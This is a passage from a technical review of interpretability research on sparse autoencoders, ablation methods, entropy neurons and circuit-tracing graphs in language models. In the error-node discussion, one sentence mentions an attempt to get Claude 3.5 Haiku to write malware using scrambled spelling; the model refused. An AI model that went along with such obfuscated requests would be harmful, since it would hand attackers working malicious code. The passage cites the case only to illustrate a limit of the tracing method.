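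The right weight also depends on the rest of the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different settings, the same weight of 0.3 switched off nearly every latent, and the SAE explained nothing outside PC1. On Pythia-1.4B, a weight of 0.1 raised top-50 sharing from 10% to 94% without worsening reconstruction, while a weight of 10 cut L0 from 64 to 8 and more than doubled the content error.

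Starting training with one latent aligned to PC1 was less successful. In GPT-2 it reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing to 68%, but content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165 and about a quarter fewer latents were in use by the end of training. An SAE can keep a dedicated PC1 latent under TopK, but training doesn't necessarily make good use of the capacity this frees.

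### Taking PC1 out of the dictionary

The second remedy, the PC1 bypass, removes the problem from the SAE's task. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The attention sinks keep working, and the SAE has nothing to tile. A simpler version leaves an existing SAE unchanged and excludes latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the importance ranking. The table shows how many latents had a match in another run:

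| Model | Whole dictionary, standard | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned latents excluded | Top 50, bypass | Whole dictionary, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% | 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% | 62% |

The bypass also improved reconstruction, most of all in Qwen. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. The extra loss from running the model on the reconstruction fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% elsewhere. The bypass stores one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan also tested it with $k$ reduced to 63 to offset the extra number. Qwen kept nearly all of the gain, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

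The improvement comes from freed slots. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE filled about 63 of its 64 slots with latents that were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE filled about three slots with such latents, but Qwen's filled 27.

We think Qwen's 27 slots represent a constant offset that preprocessing created. Delisle and Tan subtract the average activation before training, and a few tokens with massive activations pull that average far along PC1. From their figures, we estimate that Qwen's massive activations have a size of about 15,000. They occur at 1.9% of tokens, so subtracting the average shifts every ordinary token by about 280, roughly four times the typical size of the rest of its activation. The decoder bias could in principle absorb this offset. But with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 20,000 steps, the optimiser could move each coordinate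 of the bias by only about 6, and massive activations lie in just a few coordinates. If this is right, some latents fired on ordinary tokens to cancel the offset.

The bypass gave mixed results on other tests. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. With standard SAEs, the edits never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass SAEs, they worked 7% of the time on GPT-2, 38% on Pythia-1.4B and 2% on Qwen. Excluding the aligned latents from the standard ranking worked about as well. With the bypass, automated descriptions of the top latents became more accurate in five models but less accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

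The bypass handles one known always-active signal by hand. It works because PC1 is easy to find and far larger than anything else, which would not be true of a dozen weaker dense signals. The resulting dictionary also does not account for the attention sinks, because the component that drives them bypasses it.

### Different latents, similar subspaces

Even with the bypass, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, so PC1 explains why the top of the ranking was unstable but not why dictionaries differ in general. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied these wider differences with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

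Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random samples of stable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing random samples of unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate. The apparent conflict with Delisle and Tan may arise because tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so random samples would contain few of them. Massive activations may also have contributed little of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their SAEs explained only 89% of the variance, whereas reproducing PC1 alone would explain about 97% if it were as dominant as in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 activations.

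The directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set from one run also approximated the unstable sets from other runs well, so these latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a toy model with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Latents for the 80 recurred in almost every run, while each latent for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself.

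In the real model, the shared subspace is less informative because it is so large. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%. Delisle and Tan also compared overlap with chance for a broad group of latents aligned with PC1. The subspaces from different runs overlapped more than chance predicts but were far from identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, and 0.36 in Qwen, where chance would give 0.04.

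It is also unclear how far frequent latents share this instability. The dense latents in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* were unstable, but Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently firing latents in one Pythia SAE appeared in all nine runs. The studies may have looked at different parts of a model, and an MLP's output need not contain the same dense signals as the residual stream.

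SAEs trained with only an L1 penalty were the most reproducible in all three comparisons of SAE designs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 0.3% of these SAEs' latents were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at a similar L0. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the latents are correct. In the absorption example, the L1 penalty favoured directions that mixed a general feature with specific ones, so every run could learn the same wrong directions.

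## Interventions: what a component does compared with how often it fires

Researchers usually test a component's functional role by ablation, which replaces its output with another value. The choice of value matters most for components that are always active. The rest of the model may never have received a zero from such a component, so setting it to zero can do far more damage than losing its information would. Delisle and Tan's importance rankings, which tiling inflated, also depended partly on this choice.

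### What each kind of ablation tests

We can write a component's output on input $x$ as a constant plus a varying part,

$$c(x) = \mu + v(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average output and $v(x)$ averages zero with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose that changing the output does damage equal to the square of the change. Setting the output to zero then does an average damage of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, and setting it to its mean does $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with the component's output on an unrelated input, known as resample ablation, does $2\sigma^2$, because the two varying parts differ independently.

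Take a component that outputs either 9.9 or 10.1 on every token, equally often. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 0.01. The table compares it with the position signal from the earlier 100-token example and with a component that is usually off:

| Component's output | Zero | Mean | Value from a random token | Value from the same position in another text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 or 10.1 on every token | 100.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
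| Position, from 1 to 100 | 3,383.5 | 833.25 | 1,666.5 | 0 |
| 10 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The nearly constant component looks 100 times as important as the rare one under zero ablation, but 99 times less important under mean ablation.

Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the component's output, including the constant part. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and tests whether the model uses the variation. Resample ablation also tests the variation, but it gives later layers wrong information instead of none. If the new value comes from the same position in another text, a component that tracks only position has zero measured effect, as with the paired prompts described earlier. Later layers may still need the nearly constant component's output of about 10, but a fixed bias could supply that number just as well.

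Real models respond to changes in more complicated ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by making them treat the input as a different one or by putting them in a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any constant deletes the same information, so they attribute damage beyond that minimum to spoofing.

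They tested this on sentences that GPT-2 small must complete with the right name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the typical attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. In our example the mean is the best constant. In a real model, the best constant can be a value that the component never takes, such as zero for a signal that is always $+1$ or $-1$.

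The choice of ablation also affects which components are included in a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needs more components to perform well when everything outside it is set to zero than when it is set to its mean. Under mean ablation, a nearly constant component outside the circuit still supplies its usual output, so the circuit can leave out a component the model needs.

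### A real component that is vital at zero and replaceable at its mean

Massive activations, the extremely large values behind attention sinks, behave much like the case in the first row of the table. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that changed only these values in LLaMA-2 7B, at the point where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, infinite on all three text collections tested. Setting them to their mean gave a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, which is normal for this model. Average accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks was 37% with zeros and 69% with means.

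The researchers put the mean only where massive activations occur, so the model could still tell which tokens had them. Ordinary mean ablation puts the mean on every token. If a signal has size 100 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 1, and putting 1 on every token would give an average squared error of 99, almost as much as the 100 from zero ablation. The LLaMA-2 result therefore shows that the variation in the size of massive activations from text to text hardly matters, but it doesn't show that their location is unimportant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also preserves their location, using separate means for massive activations on starting tokens and elsewhere.

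### How firing rate affects an ablation score

Researchers often estimate the effect of ablating a latent instead of running the model again for each one. Let $f$ be the latent's value and $g$ the estimated increase in loss for each unit of $f$ removed. The estimated effect of setting the latent to zero is the average of $fg$, which splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[fg] = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(f,g).$$

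*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses a similar split and notes that the covariance can exceed the first term when a latent fires rarely. Mean ablation removes $f - \mathbb{E}[f]$ instead of $f$, so by our calculation its score is just the covariance.

Suppose a rare latent has a value of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Each unit removed raises the loss by 0.5 on the tokens where the latent fires, and changing its value on other tokens has no effect. Its zero-ablation score is 0.05, of which 0.0495 comes from the covariance between its value and its effect per unit. A constant latent with a value of 10 on every token, where each unit removed raises the loss by an average of 0.005, also scores 0.05, but its covariance is zero. Only the rare latent has any effect under mean ablation.

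A latent's firing rate can vary widely between texts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) treats the rate as a property of a latent and a text together, and describes one latent that fired at more than 50 positions in one text and at none in another. Averaging a latent's effect over all tokens can hide a large effect where it fires. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 2, its average effect is 0.0002. A latent whose removal raises the loss by 0.001 on every token has an average effect five times as large, although no single prediction depends much on it.

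Existing studies contain examples of all four combinations of firing rate and effect:

| Firing | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Large | Latent 14325 in Gemma 2 2B, whose removal changed the entropy of predictions far more than removing random latents did (Sun and colleagues) |
| Frequent | Small | Some other nullspace latents in the same model, whose removal barely changed entropy (Sun and colleagues) |
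| Rare | Large | Massive activations in LLaMA-2 7B, when set to zero (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*) |
| Rare | Small | GPT-2 latents that recur in few training runs, which fire less often than stable ones and did less damage when removed (Gerasimov and colleagues) |

The evidence for small effects is less certain than the evidence for large ones. Sun and colleagues measured only entropy in that test, so a latent that barely changed it could still affect something else. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents in groups, and some latents in a group could matter a great deal on particular texts.

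### How entropy neurons control confidence

Every prediction has some confidence, so a mechanism that adjusts confidence can be useful on any input. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually large output weights but little direct effect on any token's score. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so the weights should have shrunk if the neurons did nothing useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these "entropy neurons" affect the output.

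Like latent 14325 in Gemma, the neurons act through the normalisation before the unembedding. Let $n$ be a neuron's activation, $w$ its output weights and $r$ the rest of the residual stream. GPT-2's normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides the total by its spread $s$. With $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, and leaving out LayerNorm's centring and learned bias, the token scores are

$$\frac{W_U(r + nw)}{s} \approx \frac{W_U r}{s} \qquad \text{when } W_U w \approx 0.$$

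The neuron's output disappears from the numerator but still increases $s$, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its mean and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with $s$ free to change, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with $s$ frozen at its original value, which gives its direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, in some cases many times larger.

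Mean ablation leaves the constant part of a neuron's output in place, so if it changes the model's predictions, the model must be using the variation. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that the neurons might only add a constant bias, though it doesn't measure how much the constant part matters. In LLaMA-2 7B, ablating such neurons changed the entropy of the model's predictions but rarely changed the most likely token. Firing rates would have helped little in finding these neurons, because GPT-2's activation function seldom outputs exactly zero.

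Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, appears to make the model's predictions less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly but rose sharply on some where it had confidently predicted the wrong token. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake.

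The same neuron responds to repetition. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy. So a mechanism that applies to every prediction can still depend on particular content in the text.

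Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that control confidence without using LayerNorm. These "token frequency neurons" move the predictions towards or away from the token frequencies in the training data, which are a reasonable guess when the model is uncertain. When the researchers ablated five of them in Pythia-410M while holding the scores constant along the token-frequency direction, the loss changed much less than in an ordinary ablation.

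### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) and found that the neurons were inactive in the resulting models. This supports the proposed mechanism. But removing LayerNorm raised the loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03, so GPT-2 can do nearly as well without this way of controlling confidence. It may have learned another way while adapting to the change.

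Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested entropy neurons in five models on prompts that contradict what the models know, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. The researchers replaced the activations of all of a model's entropy neurons at once and counted how often it switched between these three kinds of answer. They tried five replacement values for each neuron, limiting the extreme ones to the range the neuron actually covers:

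| Model | Mean | Median | Most common value | Three standard deviations below the mean | Three standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.8% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.5% |

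Setting the neurons in Llama 3 8B to their mean values makes them look almost irrelevant to the answer, while setting them to high values changes nearly every answer. Each neuron reaches its high value on some inputs, but they may never all be that high at once, so much of the damage could be spoofing. The GPT-2 result for the most common value is harder to explain.

Tighidet and colleagues use mean ablation for their main results and conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in suppressing copying from the prompt. In Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, ablating these neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of random sets of neurons, but it changed no more than 1% of answers. The clearest shift was among prompts where the model had neither copied nor answered from memory. Llama copied on 6.2% of these after ablation, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated, while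 Mistral copied on none. We would expect small effects from the mechanism, because dividing every score by the same number can't change which token ranks first. The changed answers must come from something else, such as the neurons' weak direct effect on the scores.

Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain this in Llama and Mistral models. The base and chat versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. We think this conclusion is too strong, because a neuron can activate more or less often even if its output weights stay the same. Du and colleagues also considered only neurons with large output weights, but Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy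 neurons in Llama 3 8B had smaller weights than other neurons. The comparison may therefore have missed some relevant neurons.

### Pruning latents by firing rate

Entropy neurons and some dense latents clearly have a function, but an early test suggests that many frequent latents contribute more to reconstruction than to the model's predictions. Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, by December 2023 in the forum post *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. A comment under the post, apparently by Marks, describes removing the 2,041 latents in the layer 3 SAE that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, to match the L0 of a second SAE with a larger dictionary and a stronger L1 penalty.

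The table shows how much of the model's performance each version preserved, where 0% means removing the layer's output and 100% means using the real output:

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents, complete | 175 | 90.2% |
| 8,192 latents, frequent ones removed | just under 40 | 77.9% |
| 32,768 latents, stronger L1 penalty | 40 | 76.5% |

The pruned SAE had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE with the stronger penalty but did slightly better on predictions. Marks had expected the pruned SAE to recover about 72%. By our calculation, the frequent latents accounted for about 77% of all firings, yet removing them lowered the percentage recovered by only 12.3 points. Some of what they reproduced therefore seems to have had little effect on the model's output. An SAE's training loss counts all squared error equally, so latents can reduce it by reproducing variation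 that has little effect on later layers.

This is weak evidence, partly because the comparison SAE was poor. Marks and Mueller thought its L1 penalty was too large, and only 23% of its latents at that layer ever fired. The shrinkage caused by a strong L1 penalty could by itself explain a gap of 1.4 points. The reconstruction errors are also uncertain, since the post's original error figures for the SAEs were wrong. And removing the frequent latents raised the share of performance lost from 9.8% to 22.1%.

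The test is also weak evidence about always-active signals. The removed latents fired on an average of 6.6% of tokens, and many would fall below the usual 10% cut-off for dense latents. They made up a quarter of the dictionary, a far larger share than the dense latents in the JumpReLU SAEs described earlier. Marks and Mueller speculated that the excess of frequent latents came from restarting inactive ones shortly before training ended. If so, these latents have a different origin from the dense latents in Gemma, which Sun and colleagues traced to the model's activations.

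Setting the latents to zero removed both their variation and any constant they supplied. A better test would set each group of latents to its mean and compare groups that fire at different rates but change the activation by the same amount when removed. Otherwise, a group could look important only because removing it changes the activation more.

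## Circuit tracing: what graphs of sparse latents leave out

Ablating a latent can show that a model's output depends on it, but not how it works with other latents. To find that out, researchers trace circuits by scoring every latent on how much it affects some output, keeping the highest-scoring ones, and testing the selection by ablating everything else. A circuit can pass this test and still omit computation that the model performs on every input, because several of these steps can drop that computation.

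### Scoring by contrast

Researchers usually estimate these effects from gradients instead of ablating latents one at a time. In the contrastive version, they compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs just enough to change the right answer. Let $f$ and $f'$ be a latent's values on the two prompts, and let $m$ be the output of interest. The score is

$$(f - f')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f},$$

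where the gradient is the change in $m$ for each unit of $f$. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The estimate becomes more accurate, but the first factor stays the same, so a latent with equal values on both prompts always scores zero.

For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Their output of interest is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Imagine a model in which this difference is the product of two latents, one for the number of the subject and one that registers that a verb is due. A third latent adds 5 to the scores of both verbs. (We let latents be negative here for simplicity.)

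| Latent | Values on the two prompts | Contrastive score | Effect of removing it from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject is plural | +1 and −1 | 2 | Difference falls from 1 to 0 |
| Verb is due, multiplies the first latent | 1 and 1 | 0 | Difference falls from 1 to 0 |
| Verb is due, adds 5 to both verbs | 1 and 1 | 0 | Difference stays at 1, but both verbs lose 5 |

The second latent is as necessary as the first. Comparing each latent with zero, instead of with its value on the corrupted prompt, gives the score $f\,\partial m/\partial f$, which is 1 for both. The third latent still scores zero because $m$ only compares the two verbs, even though the model might predict some other word entirely without that latent.

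### Graphs of a single prompt

An attribution graph can be built from a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder whose latents can write to many layers. The graph's nodes are the latents active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors, and the model's likely next tokens. Each edge is an estimate of one node's direct influence on another.

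The edges extend the calculation from our first section that Dunefsky and colleagues use for ordinary transcoders. Let $f_i(x)$ be the value of latent $i$ on input $x$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $e_j$ the encoder direction of a latent $j$ in a later layer. On the same token, latent $i$ contributes

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of latent $j$. Since the first factor is the latent's whole value and not a difference between prompts, an always-active latent keeps its edges. If its value is 10 on every token and the dot product is 0.3, it adds 3 to the later latent's input everywhere.

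The second factor depends only on the weights, so researchers can examine it without choosing any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar product to compare a latent's encoder direction with the embedding of every token. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. In principle, the same approach could reveal what an always-active latent reads and writes, even if no pair of prompts would.

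In practice, the weights contain many connections the model never uses, because two latents whose directions overlap even slightly have a nonzero product. Ameisen and colleagues found that these interference weights often made the raw weights harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts. A filter could keep only connections between latents that tend to fire together, but it would discard connections through which one latent switches another off. We also expect it would remove few of the interference weights of dense latents, because they fire alongside almost every other latent.

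### Where constant computation drops out

A transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly. Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as error nodes, so that the graph matches the model's output on the prompt. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced backward ends there. As we calculated earlier, a weak always-active signal may never justify a latent of its own. In a graph, that signal would be part of the error nodes, along with everything else the transcoder missed.

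In a small 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder latents, about 80% of the input to the most influential nodes came from latents and tokens, and the rest came from errors. But only 61% of the total influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. Less influence can be traced in the second design because its paths are longer, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 2.3, and some influence is lost to errors at each step. Raising the first percentage to the power of the average path length gives a rough estimate of the second, and the results are nearly the same as those measured, with $0.80^{2.3}$ about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ about 0.40.

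Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

SAE error also limits tests of circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablates SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B while holding the SAE's error at each layer at its original value. On its prompts, the SAEs leave between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. If the unexplained part contains a constant signal, each layer receives that signal intact whichever latents the researchers ablate.

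Attention is another gap. Dunefsky and colleagues also derive what an earlier token $s$ contributes to latent $j$ at token $t$ through one attention head:

$$A_{ts}\,(W_{OV}\,x_s \cdot e_j).$$

$A_{ts}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, $x_s$ is the state at token $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Ameisen and colleagues freeze $A_{ts}$ at its value on the prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

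They illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph connects latents for the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". They found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

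Freezing attention patterns may be especially likely to hide the effects of always-active signals, because some of them work mainly by directing attention. The head from our first section that always attends to the previous token needs a position signal to find it, but a graph with frozen patterns omits that signal's effect on where the head attends. It would also omit the effect on attention of the massive activations behind attention sinks, however much the model depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of latents, one at each token. With about 100 active latents per token, every pair of tokens has about 10,000 possible latent pairs.

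Circuit tracing also freezes the factor by which normalisation divides the residual stream. A latent that controls confidence through this factor, like latent 14325 in Gemma, would therefore have almost no edge to the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing these factors also explains why their graphs inaccurately predict the size of an intervention's effects, an error that grows over successive layers.

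The graph omits constant offsets because none of its four kinds of node represents a bias. In Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, the decoder bias adds a fixed amount, $b_{\text{dec}} \cdot e_j$, to the input of a later latent. Suppose that amount is 5 and the latent fires when its input exceeds 5.5. A content latent that adds 1 then appears to activate it alone, although the bias supplies most of the input needed.

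Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues also prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. In one graph, the default setting kept 55 nodes, while a looser one kept 236.

Pruning each prompt's graph separately can remove a latent whose influence is small but constant. Suppose one latent has 0.5% of the influence on every prompt, and another has 20% on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. The first has more influence on average (0.5% compared with 0.2%), but if the cut-off is 1%, it appears in no graph, while the second appears whenever it is active.

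A function can also be present in every graph without anyone recognizing it as the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. Each latent was active in only some of the contexts where the word might come next, and latents from larger transcoders were even more specific. The researchers work around this by grouping related latents by hand. An always-active function split among hundreds of latents would be much harder to group, because each graph would contain only a few of them.

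An attribution graph includes only active latents by default, so it omits any that the model has suppressed. Comparing prompts can sometimes reveal them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when the question is about a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison can reveal a latent that is active on only one of the prompts, but not one that is equally active on both.

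### Removing one latent changes which others fire

Researchers can test an edge by removing the earlier latent and checking whether the later one responds as the graph predicts. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, did this with pairs of TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. In 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept. The latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

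The cause is near-ties at the TopK cutoff, as in the paraphrase test by Huang and colleagues. When a latent enters the top $k$, its value jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the set of active latents fixed. Li's margin graph instead adds the predicted change to every latent's score and reselects the top $k$.

The table compares the two on one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs. The middle column gives the typical error in predicting the next layer's latents, relative to the size of the true change. For the last column, Li put the predicted values back into the model and measured the error in its preference between singular and plural verbs.

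| Prediction | Error in the next layer's latents | Error in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 0.237 |
| Same latents stay active | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Select the top $k$ again | 0.121 | 0.285 |

Reapplying the TopK selection predicts the latents far better but the model's output worse, even worse than predicting no change. Together, the latents that switch on or off imply a change in the residual stream 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual one. In the real model, the SAE's error also changes and cancels the excess, but the test held the error fixed. Much of the switching therefore comes from the TopK rule rather than from a change in what the model computes.

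Edges from always-active latents are harder to interpret in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents active on each token. Suppose a position latent takes up one of these slots on every token in two consecutive SAEs. Removing it from the first could push its counterpart in the second below the cutoff, and on each token some unrelated latent would take the free slot. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that position suppresses many topics.

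The problem is much smaller without TopK. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, assuming that the same latents stay active gave an error of 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which compares each latent with its own threshold rather than with other latents, although a latent's value still jumps when it crosses that threshold. Li did not test a JumpReLU pair.

The cutoff also affects comparisons between training runs. Li rewrote the graph from one SAE pair in terms of the latents of another pair, trained from a different random start. Using all of the second pair's latents recovered 85% of the original graph, but using only the active ones recovered 47%. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered nearly three quarters of the difference. Two graphs can therefore look different mainly because slightly different latents passed the cutoff.

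### Do different tasks share a core?

If a model has an always-active circuit, circuits for unrelated tasks should have it in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looks for such overlap across six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it keeps the 10% of units with the highest contrastive scores. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear for at least half the prompts. The study does this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons:

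| Units | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are largely the same across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks share three attention heads and 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. One of the heads is an attention sink, which gives 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. The other two attend to the tokens that matter for the task. In a related test across all five models, removing the components that two tasks shared did more damage than removing those specific to either, except on addition.

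These results support the idea of an always-active core, but they don't show what it computes. An MLP block's score depends on its whole output, so the block can score highly if any of its thousands of neurons respond differently to the two prompts. Two tasks may therefore share a block but use entirely different neurons. The neuron circuits fit this explanation, since they hardly overlap except between two sets of questions from the same science benchmark.

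But the neuron results can't rule out a shared core either. The corrupted prompts keep the format of the originals and change only a detail, such as the numbers to be added or the order of the answers. A neuron that does the same job on both prompts scores close to zero on every task, so none of the circuits include it. The overlap would be near zero whether or not the tasks share a set of always-active neurons.

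SAE latents gave similar results to neurons in Gemma 2 2B. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's circuit was in the task's circuit, versus 9.4% for neurons, and ablation was about as specific to the task. The circuits had 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons. Only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents received a score on any one prompt.

One of the Gemma results also shows that a unit can recur across prompts without being necessary. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, 256 latents appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing the top-scoring latents for each prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The shared latents probably represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name vary from one prompt to the next.

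The size of the shared core also depends on the scoring method. With the main method, between 45% and 88% of the components in two tasks' combined circuits appeared in both, depending on the model. With a second method, RelP, the share was 11% to 31%. RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants when it calculates gradients, much as attribution graphs do. We suspect this reduces the credit given to shared components, but the two methods differ in other ways, and the study doesn't isolate the cause.

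### How sparse are circuits of neurons?

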